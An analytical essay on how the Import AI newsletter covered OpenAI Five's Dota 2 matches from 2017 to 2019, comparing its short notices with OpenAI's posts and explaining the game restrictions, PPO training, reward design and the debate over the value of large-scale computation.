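# Import AI's coverage of OpenAI Five and Dota 2, 2018 to 2019

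## The newsletter, its author and the Dota 2 project

Import AI is a weekly email newsletter on artificial intelligence research and policy. Jack Clark, then a technology journalist, started it in 2016 and kept writing it after he joined OpenAI, an AI research company in San Francisco, later that year. In 2018 and 2019 OpenAI was training a system, OpenAI Five, to play the video game Dota 2 as a full team of five. The system beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. Clark was therefore covering his own employer's project, which he did in a few short notices. He wrote at greater length about this kind of training in items on other laboratories' work.

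### Import AI in 2018

The newsletter was free. Its second issue, Clark's *Microsoft’s AI chips, George Hotz’s bandwidth bill, and Spy! VS Spy!* (2016), is dated 8 August 2016, so the newsletter probably began at the start of that month. By April 2018 it had more than ten thousand expert readers, according to a witness biography on the U.S. House of Representatives website (2018). The figure presumably came from Clark.

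Most of an issue consisted of short items on new papers, datasets and company news. A typical item had a headline, a joke or gloss beneath it, a few paragraphs on the method and results, a verdict labelled "Why it matters", and a link. Clark covered other laboratories' papers in roughly this way. In issue 101, of 2 July 2018, *Teaching robots to grasp with two-stage networks; Silicon Valley VS Government AI* (Clark, 2018) described a Stanford University experiment in which a robot arm learned to pick up a toy hammer and use it. He reported that the experiment used 18,000 computer-generated training objects and achieved success rates of about 80% at hammering and 71% at sweeping. He judged these rates far too low to interest a business, but thought cheaper computing and better simulators pointed to faster progress in robotics.

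A policy section followed the research items in that issue. Matthew van der Merwe, a reader who had offered to write it, supplied the text, and Clark lightly edited it. The section was new that summer; issue 99, *Using AI to generate phishing URLs*, had appeared in June without one. OpenAI Bits & Pieces came next, where Clark wrote as "we" and usually gave his employer's news a sentence or two and a link. The issue closed with a short science fiction story under the heading Tech Tales. The sections varied from week to week. Issue 110, *Training smarter robots with NavigationNet; DIY drone surveillance*, goes straight from the research items to the story, so a week without an OpenAI section was not unusual. Some issues also carried labelled advertising, including a Facebook job notice in August 2017.

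Clark had covered distributed computing for The Register and neural networks for Bloomberg, and he still says he was the world's only reporter on each beat. In issue 4 he told readers that he was joining OpenAI as strategy and communications director and would keep writing the newsletter in his spare time. He later became OpenAI's policy director and then co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

### What makes Dota 2 hard for a machine

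The American company Valve released Dota 2 in 2013. Two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the enemy base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, with its own abilities. Weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, continually march towards the enemy base. Players earn gold by killing creeps and spend it on items that make their heroes stronger.

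*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final paper on the project, gives the length of a typical game as 45 minutes. At 30 frames a second, that is about 81,000 frames. OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, so it made some 20,000 decisions per game. The benefit of an early decision may appear only half an hour later, and a learning system has to work out which of the thousands of decisions made by then contributed to it.

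Much of the game is also out of sight. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, so good players infer where their opponents are and what they are planning. Chess and Go hide nothing. In its announcement of the five-player system, OpenAI (2018) set the three games side by side:

| | Dota 2 | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves in a game | about 20,000 | under 40 | under 150 |
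| Valid choices at an average move | about 1,000 | 35 | 250 |
| Values that describe what a player sees | about 20,000 | about 70 | about 400 |
| Hidden information | yes | no | no |

Some of these gaps depend on how one counts. Chess players treat a turn by White and the reply by Black as one move, which is probably why Berner and colleagues later gave chess 80 moves instead of 40. They also changed the counts of values, to about 16,000 for Dota 2, around 1,000 for chess and around 6,000 for Go. Dota 2 needs fewer than three times as many values as Go on these 2019 figures, compared with fifty times as many on the 2018 figures. The moves also differ in importance. OpenAI noted that most single actions in Dota 2 have little effect, whereas almost every move in chess or Go is strategic. The hidden map and the long wait between an action and its result are real differences however one counts.

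Players also choose their heroes. In 2019 they could pick from 117, which allows about 168 million different teams of five. Abilities combine, so a hero that is strong in one team may be poor in another. OpenAI Five never played with the full range. It supported 17 heroes when it met the world champions, enough for 6,188 teams, and OpenAI also left out certain items. OpenAI called the missing parts of the game "restrictions", and they mattered a good deal to what each of its results meant.

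A team's five heroes must also act together. OpenAI Five controlled each hero with a separate copy of the same neural network. The copies could not send each other messages, so any cooperation had to come from training.

### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions to choose by trying them. After it acts, it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the outcome. Training makes the program more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward.

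Killing creeps is a simple example. The player who lands the final blow on an enemy creep collects the gold. An untrained hero attacks at random, but occasionally it lands the final blow and its reward goes up. Training then makes the hero slightly more likely to attack the next time a nearly dead creep is within reach. Over enough games, the hero learns to wait for the right moment without a programmer having written a rule for it.

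OpenAI built its reward mostly from the statistics that players use to judge themselves, such as wealth, kills, deaths and last hits. A one-against-one bot that the team trained only on wins and losses learned about ten times more slowly and reached a semi-professional level, well short of OpenAI's best bot. OpenAI described the five-player system as using no human data, which was right in the sense that it copied no recorded games. But the team still used people's knowledge of Dota 2 to choose the rewards and to write lists of which items to buy.

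With five heroes, someone also has to decide who gets the reward. Gershgorn (2018), in *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team*, reported that the bots at first played selfishly and stole kills from one another. OpenAI's remedy was a setting it named "team spirit". Call it τ, a number between 0 and 1:

hero's training reward = (1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average reward

Suppose one hero earns 5 points for a kill and its four teammates earn nothing. If τ is 0, that hero keeps all 5 points, but if τ is 1, each of the five heroes gets 1 point, whichever of them made the kill. OpenAI raised τ from 0 to 1 during training, so the heroes first learned to pursue their own rewards and then the team's.

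In self-play, the system plays against copies of itself, so its opponents are always about as good as it is, even as it improves. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions, to guard against what the team called "strategy collapse".

*More on Dota 2* (2017) describes an example of self-play from August 2017. A new version of OpenAI's one-against-one bot kept losing a lot of health at the start of each game, which the team thought was a fault. The bot was actually baiting its opponents, all copies of itself, into attacking too eagerly. With further self-play the copies learned to counter the trick, and the problem went away. OpenAI concluded from the project that a system that learns from a fixed set of examples can only be as good as those examples, whereas in self-play the data improves as the player does.

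### The one-against-one bot of 2017

OpenAI chose Dota 2 to test methods it hoped to use elsewhere. It argued that complex video games are closer than board games to the messiness of the real world, so a system that mastered one might be highly general. Dota 2 was also practical to work with because it ran on Linux and had a programming interface. The project also tested a belief held by most reinforcement learning researchers, including OpenAI's own, that such long games would require fundamentally new techniques. Skill at a single game is fairly weak evidence of generality, and OpenAI said it would ultimately judge the project by its use on real-world tasks.

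The team began with a small part of the game. Its first result, on 1 March 2017, was a hero that learned to attack a scripted opponent while keeping its distance. In May a human tester who ranked above only about 15% of players was still improving faster than the bot. By early June the bot could beat him, and on 8 July it narrowly won its first game against a semi-professional. A month later it was beating leading professionals, including Arteezy 10–0 and Sumail, whom OpenAI considered the top one-against-one player in the world, 6–0.

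On 11 August 2017 OpenAI's bot beat Danylo "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion, 2–0 on the main stage of The International, the annual Dota 2 world championship. OpenAI's announcement that day, *Dota 2* (2017), described a bot that had learned the game "from scratch by self-play". Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's backers, called the game "vastly more complex" than chess and Go in a tweet that Morris (2017) quoted in Fortune.

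Musk's comparison fits the full game much better than the match that Dendi lost. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* pointed out that the match had one player on each side, both using the same hero, Shadow Fiend. A player won by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower (Synced, 2018), so most of the strategy of a 45-minute team game never came up. The day after the match, Irpan (2017) guessed in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* that the bot could play no other match-up. As a rule of thumb, he assumed that anything not shown in a demonstration did not work yet, though he did not hold this against the result.

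The phrase "from scratch" also needed qualifying, and OpenAI provided most of the qualifications five days later, when it described combining self-play with "small amounts of 'coaching'". The bot chose its purchases from a list written by people. When a professional, Pajkatt, beat it by buying an unusual item early, the team added that purchase to the list. The team had also trained one opening manoeuvre separately. Visitors to The International played more than 1,000 games against the bot and found several ways to beat it. In one, the player lured a growing crowd of creeps around the map until the bot's tower fell. Fixing such weaknesses one at a time might be enough for one-on-one games, but OpenAI accepted that a five-player system would have to handle situations it had never encountered.

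Clark covered the bot briefly twice that month. In issue 56 he also gave his own view that self-play, with a little human effort and a lot of computing, could quickly take a system from below human level to above it, at least in narrow domains. He thought this was "a taste of things to come."

His colleagues had similar ideas. Once the bot was beating professionals, Jonathan Raiman of the Dota team recalled in Synced, people began to say that the full game might be possible "if we're able to put enough computers together and run the same algorithm". Even so, in August 2017 OpenAI suggested starting with imitation, by copying the moves in 5.8 million games it had collected from expert players. The five-player system it unveiled ten months later used none of those games.

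OpenAI Five's public record comes down to four dates:

- **25 June 2018:** OpenAI announced that OpenAI Five had begun to beat amateur teams, under heavy restrictions.
- **5 August 2018:** OpenAI Five won the Benchmark match, a best-of-three against four former professionals and one other strong player.
- **Late August 2018:** It lost two exhibition games against professionals at The International.
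- **13 April 2019:** It beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none at the OpenAI Five Finals.

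## What each issue reported, and what it left out

Clark reported three of these four events after they happened. He announced the other, the Benchmark match, in advance, but the newsletter's web archive has no report of the result. His notices were a few lines each, and most of what a reader needed to judge the results was in OpenAI's own posts.

### The first wins over amateur teams

OpenAI announced the five-player system on Monday 25 June 2018, the same day that Clark published issue 100 of *Import AI*. His notice in issue 101, a week later, was one sentence and a link. He wrote that OpenAI had released "an update giving progress on our Dota project", and described the project as training large-scale systems to beat humans at a difficult strategy game with hidden information. He mentioned beating humans only as the aim, so readers had to follow the link to learn that the system had already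 done so.

In the linked post OpenAI listed five human teams, all of which had played under its restrictions:

| Opponents | Standing among Dota 2 players | Result for OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Best team of OpenAI employees | 46th percentile | won every game |
| Strong spectators who had never played as a team | 90th to 99th percentile | won every game |
| Valve employees | 46th to 90th percentile | won every game |
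| Amateur team that trained together | 93rd percentile | won two of the first three games |
| Semi-professional team that trained together | 99th percentile | won two of the first three games |

The 6 June version achieved the clean sweeps. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI Five had only split two games with the OpenAI employees, who were about average players, so it was improving very quickly. The results against the two trained teams are more impressive but less certain. OpenAI arranged those games informally, expecting to lose badly, and gave the score for only the first three against each team.

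The restrictions also made the game much smaller than the one professionals play. They removed wards and Roshan, which OpenAI said were central to professional play. Wards are items that reveal a hidden part of the map, which teams usually use to see what the other team is doing. Roshan is a powerful monster that teams fight over because killing it brings a large advantage.

OpenAI was fairly open about the system's physical advantages. The system reacted in 80 milliseconds on average, faster than a person, and immediately received the positions, health and items that a human player has to check by hand. Its rate of about 150 to 170 actions a minute was not unusually high. OpenAI thought the contest was reasonably fair, partly because people had learned from its one-against-one bot and adapted to it.

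Even with these advantages, OpenAI Five was only about as good at last-hitting as the median player, according to Blitz, a professional commentator who had also played against it. Its strength was teamwork. It repeatedly gave up the path it could defend most easily to take control of the one the enemy could defend most easily, which forced the fighting onto ground that suited it. Blitz said he had learned this tactic only after eight years of play, when a professional team explained it to him.

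None of this was in issue 101, but the next two issues added a little. In issue 102, in an item on a DeepMind system, Clark mentioned Dota 2 as a game in which AI could now beat talented humans, so readers learned more about the result than they had from his notice. Issue 103 had an item on a misnamed variable in the video game Aliens: Colonial Marines that had disabled much of the enemies' behaviour for years. Clark added that OpenAI's Dota system had improved dramatically once the team fixed bugs that had never stopped the program from running. One of the bugs OpenAI described in June gave heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25, so training discouraged them from getting stronger. OpenAI Five had beaten its amateur opponents before the team fixed these bugs.

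### The Benchmark match

Issue 104 announced the next match in two sentences. Clark wrote that OpenAI had removed "many of the restrictions on our 5v5 bots" and would play "in a couple of weeks", and sent readers to the company's blog for details. He did not give the date, the opponents or any of the restrictions. The main change was an increase in the number of heroes, from five to 18 by the time of the match. OpenAI had also taught the system to place wards.

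Below the announcement Clark linked to an interview in Rock Paper Shotgun, a PC gaming site, with the games AI researcher Mike Cook. According to the headline, Cook wanted OpenAI's bots "to teach him, not beat him". Clark described the interview as lengthy but did not summarise Cook's views, so newsletter readers got only the headline. Cook's wish was reasonable, because OpenAI had reported in June that dozens of professionals practised against its one-against-one bot in the months after The International of 2017. According to Blitz, the bot's fast style had changed how people approached one-against-one games. But these players were learning by losing to a strong opponent, and OpenAI did not show its bots playing alongside people until the following April.

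Clark published issue 105, the last before the match, on 30 July. It included a substantial item on Dota 2, about another group's paper. The researchers had cut records of more than 100,000 matches into 60-second slices and trained a model to predict the winner from a single slice. Their model was on average about three percentage points more accurate than Dota Plus, a paid service that shows players their chance of winning. Clark explained the method, the results and two ways to extend the work. He also noted that companies were experimenting with games like Dota, but did not name OpenAI or mention that its match was six days away. The issue's OpenAI section was about the company's Scholars programme.

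The match took place on 5 August before a live audience and about 100,000 stream viewers. The human team was Blitz, Cap, Fogged, Merlini and MoonMeander, whom OpenAI (2018) put at the 99.95th percentile of Dota players. OpenAI Five won the first game in just under 22 minutes and the second in just under 25, about half the usual time, so neither was close. Earlier that day, it had beaten a team of audience volunteers in 14 minutes.

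With the best-of-three already decided, OpenAI let the audience choose the system's heroes for the third game. The audience deliberately picked a bad combination, and the human team won in just under 36 minutes.

Hero selection, or drafting, probably mattered a good deal in the first two games as well. In late June OpenAI had added an output to the network that estimated its probability of winning, and the team later realised it could use this to choose heroes. It made up an opening frame for every possible match-up, read off the network's estimate for each and used a program to search for the best picks. With 18 heroes there are 8,568 ways to choose one team and 1,287 ways to choose the other from the remaining 13, which gives about 11 million match-ups.

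After the first draft, the network estimated its chance of winning at 95%, although human observers thought the teams were about even. The estimate was 76.2% after the second draft and 2.9% after the audience's, and it never rose above 17% in that last game. The system won the first two games and lost the third, as the opening estimates predicted. Three games are too few to show how accurate the estimates were, but they suggest that the system had learned something useful about which heroes worked together. Some of its advantage may have come from training on these 18 heroes under these rules, whereas its opponents had learned a game with more than a hundred heroes.

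The archived web versions of issues 106, 107 and 108 do not report the match, a fairly impressive win for OpenAI Five, and have no section of OpenAI news. The emails sent to subscribers could have differed, but there is no particular reason to think so. OpenAI published the result on Monday 6 August, which may have been too late for issue 106 but not for the two issues after it.

### Two losses at The International

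In June, OpenAI had publicly set a goal of beating a team of top professionals at The International in August, with a limited set of heroes as the only remaining restriction. It warned that it might not succeed. It lost both games it played there, on 22 and 23 August.

The heading of Clark's notice in issue 109 ended with the words "loses twice", so even a reader who skimmed the issue would have learned the result. A second heading directly underneath, about OpenAI playing "competitive-level Dota in Vancouver", gives no result and looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.

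The text below the headings is almost entirely OpenAI's. The company's post of 23 August, *The International 2018* (2018), opens with a sentence reporting the two losses and adding that the system had kept "a good chance of winning" for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. Clark used the same sentence. The post then lists three differences from the Benchmark match: the human players were much better, a third party had chosen the heroes, and OpenAI had removed its "last major restriction". Clark kept the list's wording but ran the items together into a paragraph. He added the headings and a closing sentence saying that OpenAI would keep working on the project and share more later. He left out the post's next paragraph, in which OpenAI called the games "exciting and close" and praised the system's "incredible gameplay".

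Import AI copied a comparison of the new games with "our Benchmark 17 days ago", but the archived issues had never reported the Benchmark result. Someone who relied on the newsletter could tell that the new opponents were stronger than the old ones, but not that OpenAI Five had beaten the old ones.

Clark did not name the new opponents, though OpenAI's post described them. The first was paiN Gaming, which OpenAI called one of the top 18 teams in the world. The team was already out of the tournament, and its players had average career winnings of $350,000. paiN started well, and OpenAI Five recovered some ground mid-game but lost after about 51 minutes. The next day OpenAI Five played a 45-minute game against a team of Chinese stars with average career winnings of about $1 million, three of whom had previously been teammates. Both games lasted about as long as an even game between people,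 which gives some support to OpenAI's view that they were close.

The claim about a "good chance of winning" is harder to assess, because neither OpenAI nor Clark explained how OpenAI had measured the system's chances. The figure probably came from the network's own win estimate, since OpenAI had shown that to the audience at the Benchmark match. If so, it may have been too optimistic, because the network had learned to make these estimates from games against copies of itself, and the professionals planned better late in the game. OpenAI said the humans won the first game through "high-level strategic pushes".

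The restriction that Clark mentioned but did not describe concerned couriers, the units that carry items from a team's base to its heroes. In ordinary games at the time, each team shared one courier, which the enemy could kill. In the Benchmark match, every hero had its own invulnerable courier. OpenAI Five built its style of play around the constant supply of healing items these couriers brought, which let its heroes keep attacking when a normal team would have had to retreat and recover. Many observers complained that the result did not look like real Dota.

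OpenAI switched to a single ordinary courier for The International, and the system had only six days of training with it. The company did not think the change caused the losses. It blamed insufficient training, remaining bugs and the parts of the system that still followed hand-written rules, including its control of the courier. This may be right, but two games are too few to rule out the change as a contributing cause, and the system had little time to adjust a style that had depended on continual healing.

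The phrase "last major restriction" could also mislead, because the system still supported only 18 of the game's more than 100 heroes. Neither OpenAI's post nor Clark's notice mentioned this. OpenAI had been clearer in June, when it said that the limited hero set made the game very different from Dota at the highest level. OpenAI did attribute its standard to professionals, writing of what "most pros consider 'Real Dota' gameplay", and Clark kept that qualification.

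### The Finals and the Arena

OpenAI tried again the following spring. It announced that OpenAI Five would play the reigning world champions, OG, at the Finals, under rules similar to those at The International. OpenAI Five won two games in a row on 13 April 2019.

In a short notice in *Import AI 142*, Clark wrote that OpenAI Five had beaten "a top professional team in San Francisco" that weekend. This was accurate, but it left out that the team were the world champions, which OpenAI had put in its headline. OpenAI called the match the first time an AI had beaten the world champions in an esports game, and the first AI victory over esports professionals on a livestream. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for StarCraft II, had both beaten good professionals in private and then lost in public. Clark did not mention these earlier losses either, so a new subscriber would not have known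 that this was a second attempt.

OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement since August mainly to more training. The winning version used eight times as much computation as the one that lost at The International, and played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota against itself. OpenAI found that it beat the August version 99.9% of the time, but acknowledged that this figure somewhat overstates the gap, because Valve had since changed the game and the older version had never trained on the new rules.

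Clark also left out the number of heroes, which had fallen from 18 in August to 17. OpenAI had spent several weeks training with up to 25. The additional heroes reached about the 95th percentile of players and were still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level by April. OpenAI had not had time to find out why, but its possible explanations included a network that was too small and heroes that needed more time to catch up. It also dropped Lich, one of the original 18, because an update had changed his abilities.

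This limit is the main qualification to the win. A large part of a champion's skill is knowing which heroes to pick and how to respond to an unusual pick, and the Finals tested only a fraction of that skill in OG. Within this limit, OpenAI Five beat the best team in the world under rules much closer to normal play than those of the Benchmark match.

Clark's heading also said that the system "cooperates with humans", and the notice added that OpenAI had shown it playing alongside them. In the demonstration, the commentators Sheever and Blitz played against Capitalist and ODPixel, with copies of OpenAI Five filling the other places on each team. Sheever said that one of her bot teammates had given its life for her at some point, and joked, "I don't get that a lot with [human] teammates." The system had never trained with human teammates. OpenAI had considered a match like this for The International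 but assumed it would need special training, and was surprised by how well it worked.

Testers told OpenAI that they felt supported and had learned from playing with the bots, which is close to the request in the headline on Mike Cook's interview nine months earlier. The evidence is thin, consisting of a show match and some favourable comments. OpenAI did not report whether people won more often or improved faster with bots on their side.

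Clark ended with the OpenAI Five Arena, a website where anyone could play with or against the system. He gave the address and asked readers to "wish us luck as we try to play against the entire internet". He did not give the dates, 18 to 21 April, or mention that OpenAI also wanted to see whether people could find tricks that beat the five-player system, as they had with its one-against-one bot.

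Berner and colleagues later reported that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of more than 7,000 competitive games in the Arena, or all but roughly 40. Most of its opponents were presumably far weaker than OG, so the percentage is a poor measure of its strength against professionals. It also doesn't show whether the system had a weakness that people could exploit reliably, since a trick known to only a few teams would hardly affect the average.

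## How the newsletter presented large-scale reinforcement learning

In a one-sentence notice in issue 101, Clark described OpenAI's project as "training large-scale reinforcement learning systems" but did not explain the phrase. The reinforcement learning was mostly PPO, an algorithm OpenAI had published the year before, run on a training system that played 180 years of Dota 2 every day. After the wins over amateur teams, OpenAI concluded that it had underestimated existing algorithms. Clark made a similar argument in the newsletter over the following year, mostly in items about other laboratories.

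### The training loop

In each training cycle, the network played both sides of thousands of games at once. Each hero had its own LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of neural network that carries information forward over time. Dota requires some memory because players have to keep track of enemies who move out of sight. At each decision, the network assigned probabilities to the possible actions, and the program picked one at random according to those probabilities. The network also estimated how much reward was still to come.

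The machines running the games sent records of play to a pool of GPUs, chips that are good at neural network arithmetic. Each GPU used its share of the data to calculate how to adjust the network. The system averaged these adjustments, applied them and sent the updated network back to the machines running the games.

PPO, or Proximal Policy Optimization, determined the adjustments. The obvious approach is to make every action that turned out well more likely, but then a few lucky games can change the network so much that it loses skills it already had. PPO guards against this by maximising a "clipped" objective:

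L(θ) = average over t of min[ r_t(θ) × A_t , clip(r_t(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_t ]

- θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- t is one decision in the recorded games.
- r_t(θ) is the probability that the adjusted network gives to the action taken at t, divided by the probability it had when the hero took it.
- A_t is the advantage: how much better things went after the action than the network had predicted. It is negative if they went worse.
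- ε is a small number, often 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε, and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε.

Suppose a hero attacked a tower when the network gave that action a 10% probability, and the attack went better than predicted. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability improves the objective only up to 12%. If the attack went worse than predicted, lowering the probability improves the objective only down to 8%. The "min" keeps the full penalty when an adjustment goes the wrong way, for example by making a bad action much more likely.

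In June 2018 this loop ran on 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores. It generated 180 years of play a day, equivalent to about 65,700 games running at once, non-stop, at normal speed.

Most of the work was engineering. In Y Combinator's interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, OpenAI's Dota team said that scaling up algorithms it had already implemented was usually the fastest way to improve, and that it valued good engineers more than people who would spend months on "exotic models". Stale data was one engineering problem. At first the machines played a whole game before sending any data, and by then the network had been through thousands of updates. Berner and colleagues found that updates based on such old data were often useless or destructive. The final system sent data after every 256 decisions, or about 34 seconds of play.

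### Making distant rewards count

A reinforcement learning system usually gives less weight to rewards that are further away. OpenAI controlled this with a discount factor, γ: a reward that arrives k decisions from now counts for γ^k of its full value. OpenAI Five made a decision every 0.133 seconds, so the time after which a reward counts for half is:

half-life = 0.133 × ln(0.5) / ln(γ) seconds

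OpenAI raised the discount factor, γ, from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training. This increased the half-life of a reward's weight from 346 decisions, or about 46 seconds, to 2,310 decisions, or about five minutes. A reward ten minutes away counts for about 0.01% of its value at the lower setting and 26% at the higher one.

The longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO was half a second, so OpenAI was using the algorithm over periods about 600 times longer. Berner and colleagues later tested whether such long periods helped by taking a skilled version of the system, trained with a horizon of three minutes, and training it further with longer horizons. (Their "horizon" is about 1.4 times the half-life.) Its win rate against the original version kept rising up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains shrank. This is fairly direct evidence that an existing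 algorithm could learn to plan over many minutes.

### Ten months of training and the Rerun experiment

By April 2019 OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play had taken about 800 petaflop/s-days of computation. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations a second, so the total was roughly 7 × 10^22 operations. Berner and colleagues estimated the total more exactly, at 770 petaflop/s-days when the system beat OG and 820 when OpenAI switched it off nine days later. Both figures include only the GPUs that adjusted the network, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. Choosing actions during the games took another 30%, running the games 30%, and overheads the rest.

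On 26 August 2018, three days after the second loss at The International, the team also enlarged the network from 44 million weights to 157 million. A change like this normally means restarting training from scratch, but OpenAI used a method it called "surgery", which modifies a trained network so that it plays as well as before and can continue learning. In the simplest case, the new network has to give the same action probabilities as the old one for every possible observation. To add a unit to a layer, for example, the team gave its incoming connections random weights and its outgoing connections weights of zero. The new unit had no effect at first, but its effect could grow during training.

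OpenAI performed more than twenty surgeries in ten months, some to keep up with Valve's changes to the game. It then tested the method by training a second system, called Rerun, from scratch in May 2019. Rerun had the final rules, code and network design from the start. Its training took two months and used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a fifth of the compute used for OpenAI Five. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

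Surgery still probably saved a lot of time. Berner and colleagues roughly estimated that restarting after each major change would have stretched the project to 40 months. But the repeatedly altered network levelled off below the skill that one trained from scratch could reach. Rerun also complicates the case for scale, because the original, weaker player had used five times as much computation, much of it to find out what to train.

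Adding machines was also less efficient than the team had hoped. In small experiments on early training, using batches eight times larger reached the same skill level about 2.5 times faster, so it took roughly three times as much total computation. The team suspected that large batches would help more later in training, when the problem gets harder.

### Clark's argument for scale

Clark first made the argument in detail in issue 102, a week after the phrase about large-scale systems appeared. DeepMind had trained agents to play Capture the Flag, in which each team tries to steal the other's flag, in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. The agents learned from about 450,000 games. After twelve hours of practice against them, two professional games testers could still win only 25% of the time.

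Clark concluded from this result and the Dota 2 work that "today's existing AI techniques, combined with large-scale training" could beat talented people at complex tasks that require teamwork and long-term planning. He thought fast progress had made such results seem "weirdly unremarkable", and that this was a mistake because simple algorithms were learning something that had seemed to need special human abilities.

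The conclusion about teamwork holds up well. The phrase "existing techniques" describes DeepMind's system less accurately, because Clark himself said the system relied on several recent ideas, including agents that evolved their own internal rewards. OpenAI Five was a clearer example of an old algorithm run with more computing power.

He also noticed that these games had "a more militaristic flavor" than earlier AI research, and wanted researchers to think harder about who else their results might inspire. The concern had some basis, since a year later Clark covered in *Import AI 151* a US Army laboratory that was training agents to follow spoken commands in StarCraft II, though only in a small in-game exercise.

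In issue 106, Clark argued that scale also matters because deep learning advances by trial and error, so a laboratory that can run experiments faster will learn more. Discussing researchers at Tencent and Hong Kong Baptist University who had used 2,048 GPUs to train an image classifier in under seven minutes, he compared computers to telescopes: "the bigger the computer, the farther you may be able to see". He worried that research would split into "low compute" and "high compute" environments, widening the gap between universities and companies.

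I think this is the stronger of his two arguments, and Rerun fits it quite well. Rerun was cheap only because OpenAI had already spent ten months and a great deal of computation finding a design that worked. A university that could afford only Rerun would not have known which design to use.

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, disagreed with Clark about how much large computers mattered. Fast.ai had just helped train an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in 18 minutes for $40. In issue 107 Clark reported Howard's point that many of the field's most useful ideas, including the LSTM and the Adam optimisation method, had not needed large computers. Clark called this interesting but kept his intuition that large-scale computing "may be significant". He said he would try to write down some verifiable predictions.

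Howard and Clark could both be right, because Howard was mostly talking about where ideas come from and Clark about what becomes possible when someone scales them up. OpenAI Five doesn't settle their disagreement. It was built around an LSTM and trained with Adam, two of Howard's own examples, but nobody had beaten professional Dota teams with those ideas on a small computer.

### Sutton, Welling and AlphaStar

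Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made a much stronger claim in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first but later limits progress, and that general methods that use more computation eventually work better. His examples included chess, Go and speech recognition.

In *Import AI 140*, Clark offered TossingBot, a Google robot that learned to throw objects into boxes, as a possible counterexample. It combined a handwritten physics model with a network that learned corrections to it, and landed 82% of its throws, about as many as people did. Clark added that the robot had also needed a lot of cheap computing to train in simulation. When he covered Sutton's essay two issues earlier, he drew the political conclusion that if computation was the main source of new abilities,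 the strategic landscape of AI would reorganise around whoever had it.

In issue 143, Clark presented Sutton's view alongside a reply by Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam. Welling argued that how much human knowledge to build into a system depends on how much data is available. A system with plenty of data can learn almost everything for itself, but when there is too little, people have to build in assumptions, such as the physics of the world for a self-driving car. Clark did not take a side, but he worried that researchers who ran very large experiments would end up "speaking a different language" from those who did not.

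By Welling's criteria, Dota 2 is close to the best case for Sutton's argument, because the game can produce as much data as anyone can pay for. Even so, Berner and colleagues found that using each piece of data two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning, and they concluded that high-quality data mattered "even more than compute consumed" early in training.

Clark covered AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, in issue 131 and again concluded that relatively simple techniques could scale up to games with hidden information. The item did not mention OpenAI Five, though it was an obvious comparison. The two systems used human knowledge differently. AlphaStar began by imitating human games and then trained in a league of varied opponents, while OpenAI Five learned from self-play with some handwritten parts. Another item in the same issue covered a Chinese team that had combined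 imitation with an algorithm modelled on OpenAI Five's. There, Clark said he personally found methods that needed less human data more interesting. That preference favours OpenAI's approach, although he did not apply it to AlphaStar.

### What the Dota results supported

The results support a fairly narrow version of Clark's argument, that an existing algorithm run at very large scale can learn long plans and teamwork well enough to beat professionals at a game that can be easily simulated. They are much weaker evidence that computation matters more than human design.

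One reason is the hand-built reward. Berner and colleagues considered its extra signals important for successful training. OpenAI also pushed the system to explore by randomly assigning heroes to parts of the map in training games and penalising them for leaving. These choices built a fair amount of knowledge into a supposed example of the bitter lesson. In OpenAI's defence, the team wrote the reward once and changed it little afterwards.

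OpenAI Five also had the advantage of reading the game's data directly. Irpan had raised this about the one-against-one bot in 2017, noting that people have the same information in principle but can't attend to all of it as precisely. Berner and colleagues did not think this biased the comparison much. They wanted to study strategy, and producing images for every training game would have multiplied the computation needed. DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents learned from pixels, but in a simpler game. OpenAI Five's reaction time became less of an issue as it rose from 80 milliseconds in June 2018 to 217 in the final version, compared with about 250 for a typical person. I still expect precise information to help in a crowded fight, so some of the advantage probably wasn't strategic.

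The amount of experience is harder to dismiss. Someone who has played Dota 2 for 20,000 hours has a little over two years of experience, about one twenty-thousandth of what OpenAI Five had, and OpenAI Five's practice covered only 17 heroes. It lost with the audience's deliberately bad draft at the Benchmark match, and 29 teams beat it in the Arena. Those losses were rare, but they suggest that OpenAI Five was weaker in situations its training had not prepared it for.

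Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, reached a similar view in *Alignment Newsletter #13*, published the same day as Import AI 101. Shah was surprised that OpenAI had achieved long-term planning without anything fundamentally new. He thought the result extended to other tasks that had a simulator, a way to explore and frequent rewards. But he noted that pure reinforcement learning needed far too much experience to work without a simulator, and said he might have been more excited by a system that learned from human games first. Clark had the opposite preference. Berner and colleagues also limited their conclusion to competitive two-team environments that can run in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies, which excludes most real-world work.

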